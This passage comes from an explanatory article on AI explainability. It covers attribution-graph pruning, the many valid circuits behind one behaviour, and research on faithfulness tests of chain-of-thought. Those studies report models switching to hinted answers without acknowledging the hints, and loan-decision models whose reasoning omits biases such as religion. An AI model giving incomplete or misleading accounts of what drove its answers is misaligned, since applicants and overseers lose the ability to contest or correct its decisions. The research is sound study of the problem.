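2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the edges along each path and add up the results for all paths between two nodes. If A is the table of scaled edges, the total is B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Take each node's influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

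Suppose the lender's model is about to write "refused". An internal feature for late payments pushes towards that word with a weight of 6, and one for long-standing customers pushes against it with a weight of −2. Dividing the absolute value of each weight by their total, 8, gives scaled edges of 0.75 and 0.25. If half the input to the late-payments feature comes from the word "overdue" and half from an error node, "overdue" has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 along this path. Because the scaling removes the minus sign, a node that counts against the output can rank as highly as one that counts for it.

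### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top nodes that together account for 80 percent of the total influence, then keep the edges that account for 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and the graph explains about 20 percent less of the model's behaviour.

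The table shows the effect of different thresholds for one prompt. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable.

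Fifty-five nodes are still too many for most readers, so the researchers also group and select nodes by hand. In the acronym example, three internal features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters here, so the researchers merge the three features into one "supernode". Some grouping seems unavoidable, since no internal feature was active on all twelve of the prompts tested that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during".

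The diagrams that most readers see show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave out parts they consider necessary but "boring", such as internal features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem, just as people leave out oxygen when they explain a fire. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these hand-picked diagrams account for. The completeness scores apply to the graph before this last selection, which may affect readers' conclusions more than any earlier selection.

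They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the manual work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also takes images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

Researchers can test a graph by suppressing a node in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 to 36 + 59, but it answered 98 when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed its internal features for a number ending in 6. The graph would suggest 98 if the model added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one internal feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The responses of the copy and the original differed more in layers further from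 the change.

Some graphs leave out the step that most needs explaining. When the model picks "1945" from a list of years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the right option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. That step depends on attention, which the method holds fixed. The same problem could arise with a lender's model that picked out the relevant line of a long credit file.

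### Many circuits for one behaviour

The choice of transcoder also affects the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for a country by analogy, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer has a path through seven features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merges these into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph is wrong about the model's steps.

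Large models have too many possible explanations to list. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two directions.

They first searched the network for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right outputs on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

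Researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. A set of neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

This is a harder problem than the loan applicant's two counterfactuals, which are both true because each describes a different change to her file. Two circuits that trace the same output to different internal steps are conflicting accounts of how the network works.

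Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

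Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are far larger and do many more things at once, so these counts don't directly apply to them. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

They also consider whether having several valid explanations matters. An explanation can be useful without being the only one if it correctly predicts what the model will do or allows someone to control it. A developer who wants to stop a model from using an applicant's postcode needs a circuit she can change to get that result, and it isn't a problem if a second circuit would also work. An auditor who has to certify that the model ignores postcodes has a harder task, because finding one circuit that doesn't use them doesn't rule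 out another that does. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a circuit.

### What a model's own account leaves out

Applicants are more likely to see an explanation in words. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought) or explain its answer afterwards. Either way, the text mentions some factors and omits others. When a language model describes SHAP values in words, a program can compare the text with the values, but a model's explanation of its own answer comes with no such values for comparison.

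Researchers test these accounts by adding a factor that they know has an effect. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

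Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, higher than in Chen's test, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

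The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used two methods on the same answers. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any of a list of key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
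|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader could therefore know about the opinion without knowing that it had affected the answer. Readers who see only the final answer may not learn about the opinion at all. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers.

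The same approach works with ordinary facts about a person as well as with artificial hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications. A program wrote two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and compared the decisions. The researchers counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

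Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical figures, it reasoned in one version that the applicant's debts were too high for approval, and in the other that her creditworthiness outweighed them. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points but usually did not cite the tone.

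The program that writes the versions can accidentally change something else, and the researchers discarded 42 percent of the candidate factors for this reason. In a separate check with biases the researchers had planted, the method caught 85 percent of the hidden ones and wrongly flagged none of those the model stated openly. A model also counts as citing a factor when it dismisses that factor. Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned demographics the most of the seven models, wrote in loan cases that they were irrelevant, but an applicant could not take that as proof that they had no effect.

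### Incomplete or untrue

An explanation can omit something without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this objection to the hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that anyone describing a model's widely distributed computation in a few sentences has to select what to include, and that many explanations judged unfaithful are merely incomplete.

To test this, they had models answer the same question up to 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of several accounts mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance rose to nearly 90 percent with 16 accounts for one small Gemma model, but stayed below 50 percent for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra accounts made little difference in these models.

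The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because an applicant normally receives only one account. If each account had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 accounts would mention it 89 percent of the time. The automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected 31 percent of the real ones.

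Their other evidence is stronger. They took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and gave it to the model with the original question and no hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's effect and wasn't just a justification added afterwards. But for someone contesting a refusal, an incomplete account can be as unhelpful as a false one, because she won't know to object if it omits that her religion influenced the decision.

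*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs, so a test based on a single run is not definitive evidence about either.

Accounts that leave things out can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation of one case helps an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

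(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70 percent of the decisions correctly without explanations and 79 percent with them, the score is the 9-point gain divided by the largest possible gain of 30 points, or 30 percent. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients or two employees who differed in at most two features. With five other language models as observers, scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even if that model was stronger, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people predict model behavior, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the new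 cases.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In predictions of income, however, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models are mostly struggling to describe how they use the most relevant factors, not hiding prejudice. Arcuschin and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because a bias that shifts a few decisions in a hundred would hardly affect an observer's accuracy.

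A model can also offer a counterfactual for its own prediction. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often changed too much or too little when generating minimal counterfactuals. This applicant could be told to change more than she needs to, such as clearing up her late payments and also staying longer in her job, or too little, such as raising only her income. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests counterfactuals by giving the altered case back to the model to see whether its answer changes. A lender could do the same before sending a letter.

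### Readers who cannot check the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such explanations affect people who can't verify an answer themselves. The 125 participants, who had a high-school education, each judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correct judgments.

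One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. False trust is the share of a group's accepted answers that were wrong, so guessing would give a rate of about 50 percent.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy |
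|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Showing people arguments for and against an answer led to the lowest false trust and the fewest wrong answers accepted. In Palod and colleagues' figures, both these arguments and summaries helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones more often than the answer alone did, and every kind of explanation reduced false trust. This contradicts their claim that only arguments for and against improved both acceptance of correct answers and rejection of wrong ones. An argument only for the answer made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of correct answers by more.

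Each group made about 200 judgements, so a gap of six or seven points in accuracy could also easily be chance, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw the full reasoning were correct slightly more often (58.9 percent) than those who saw both sides (56.7 percent).

People's ratings were a poor guide to where an explanation came from. In 83 percent of cases, they said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written the argument without access to the original reasoning. They said the same of the full reasoning in only 56.5 percent of cases. People accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6 percent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful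 (55.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent).
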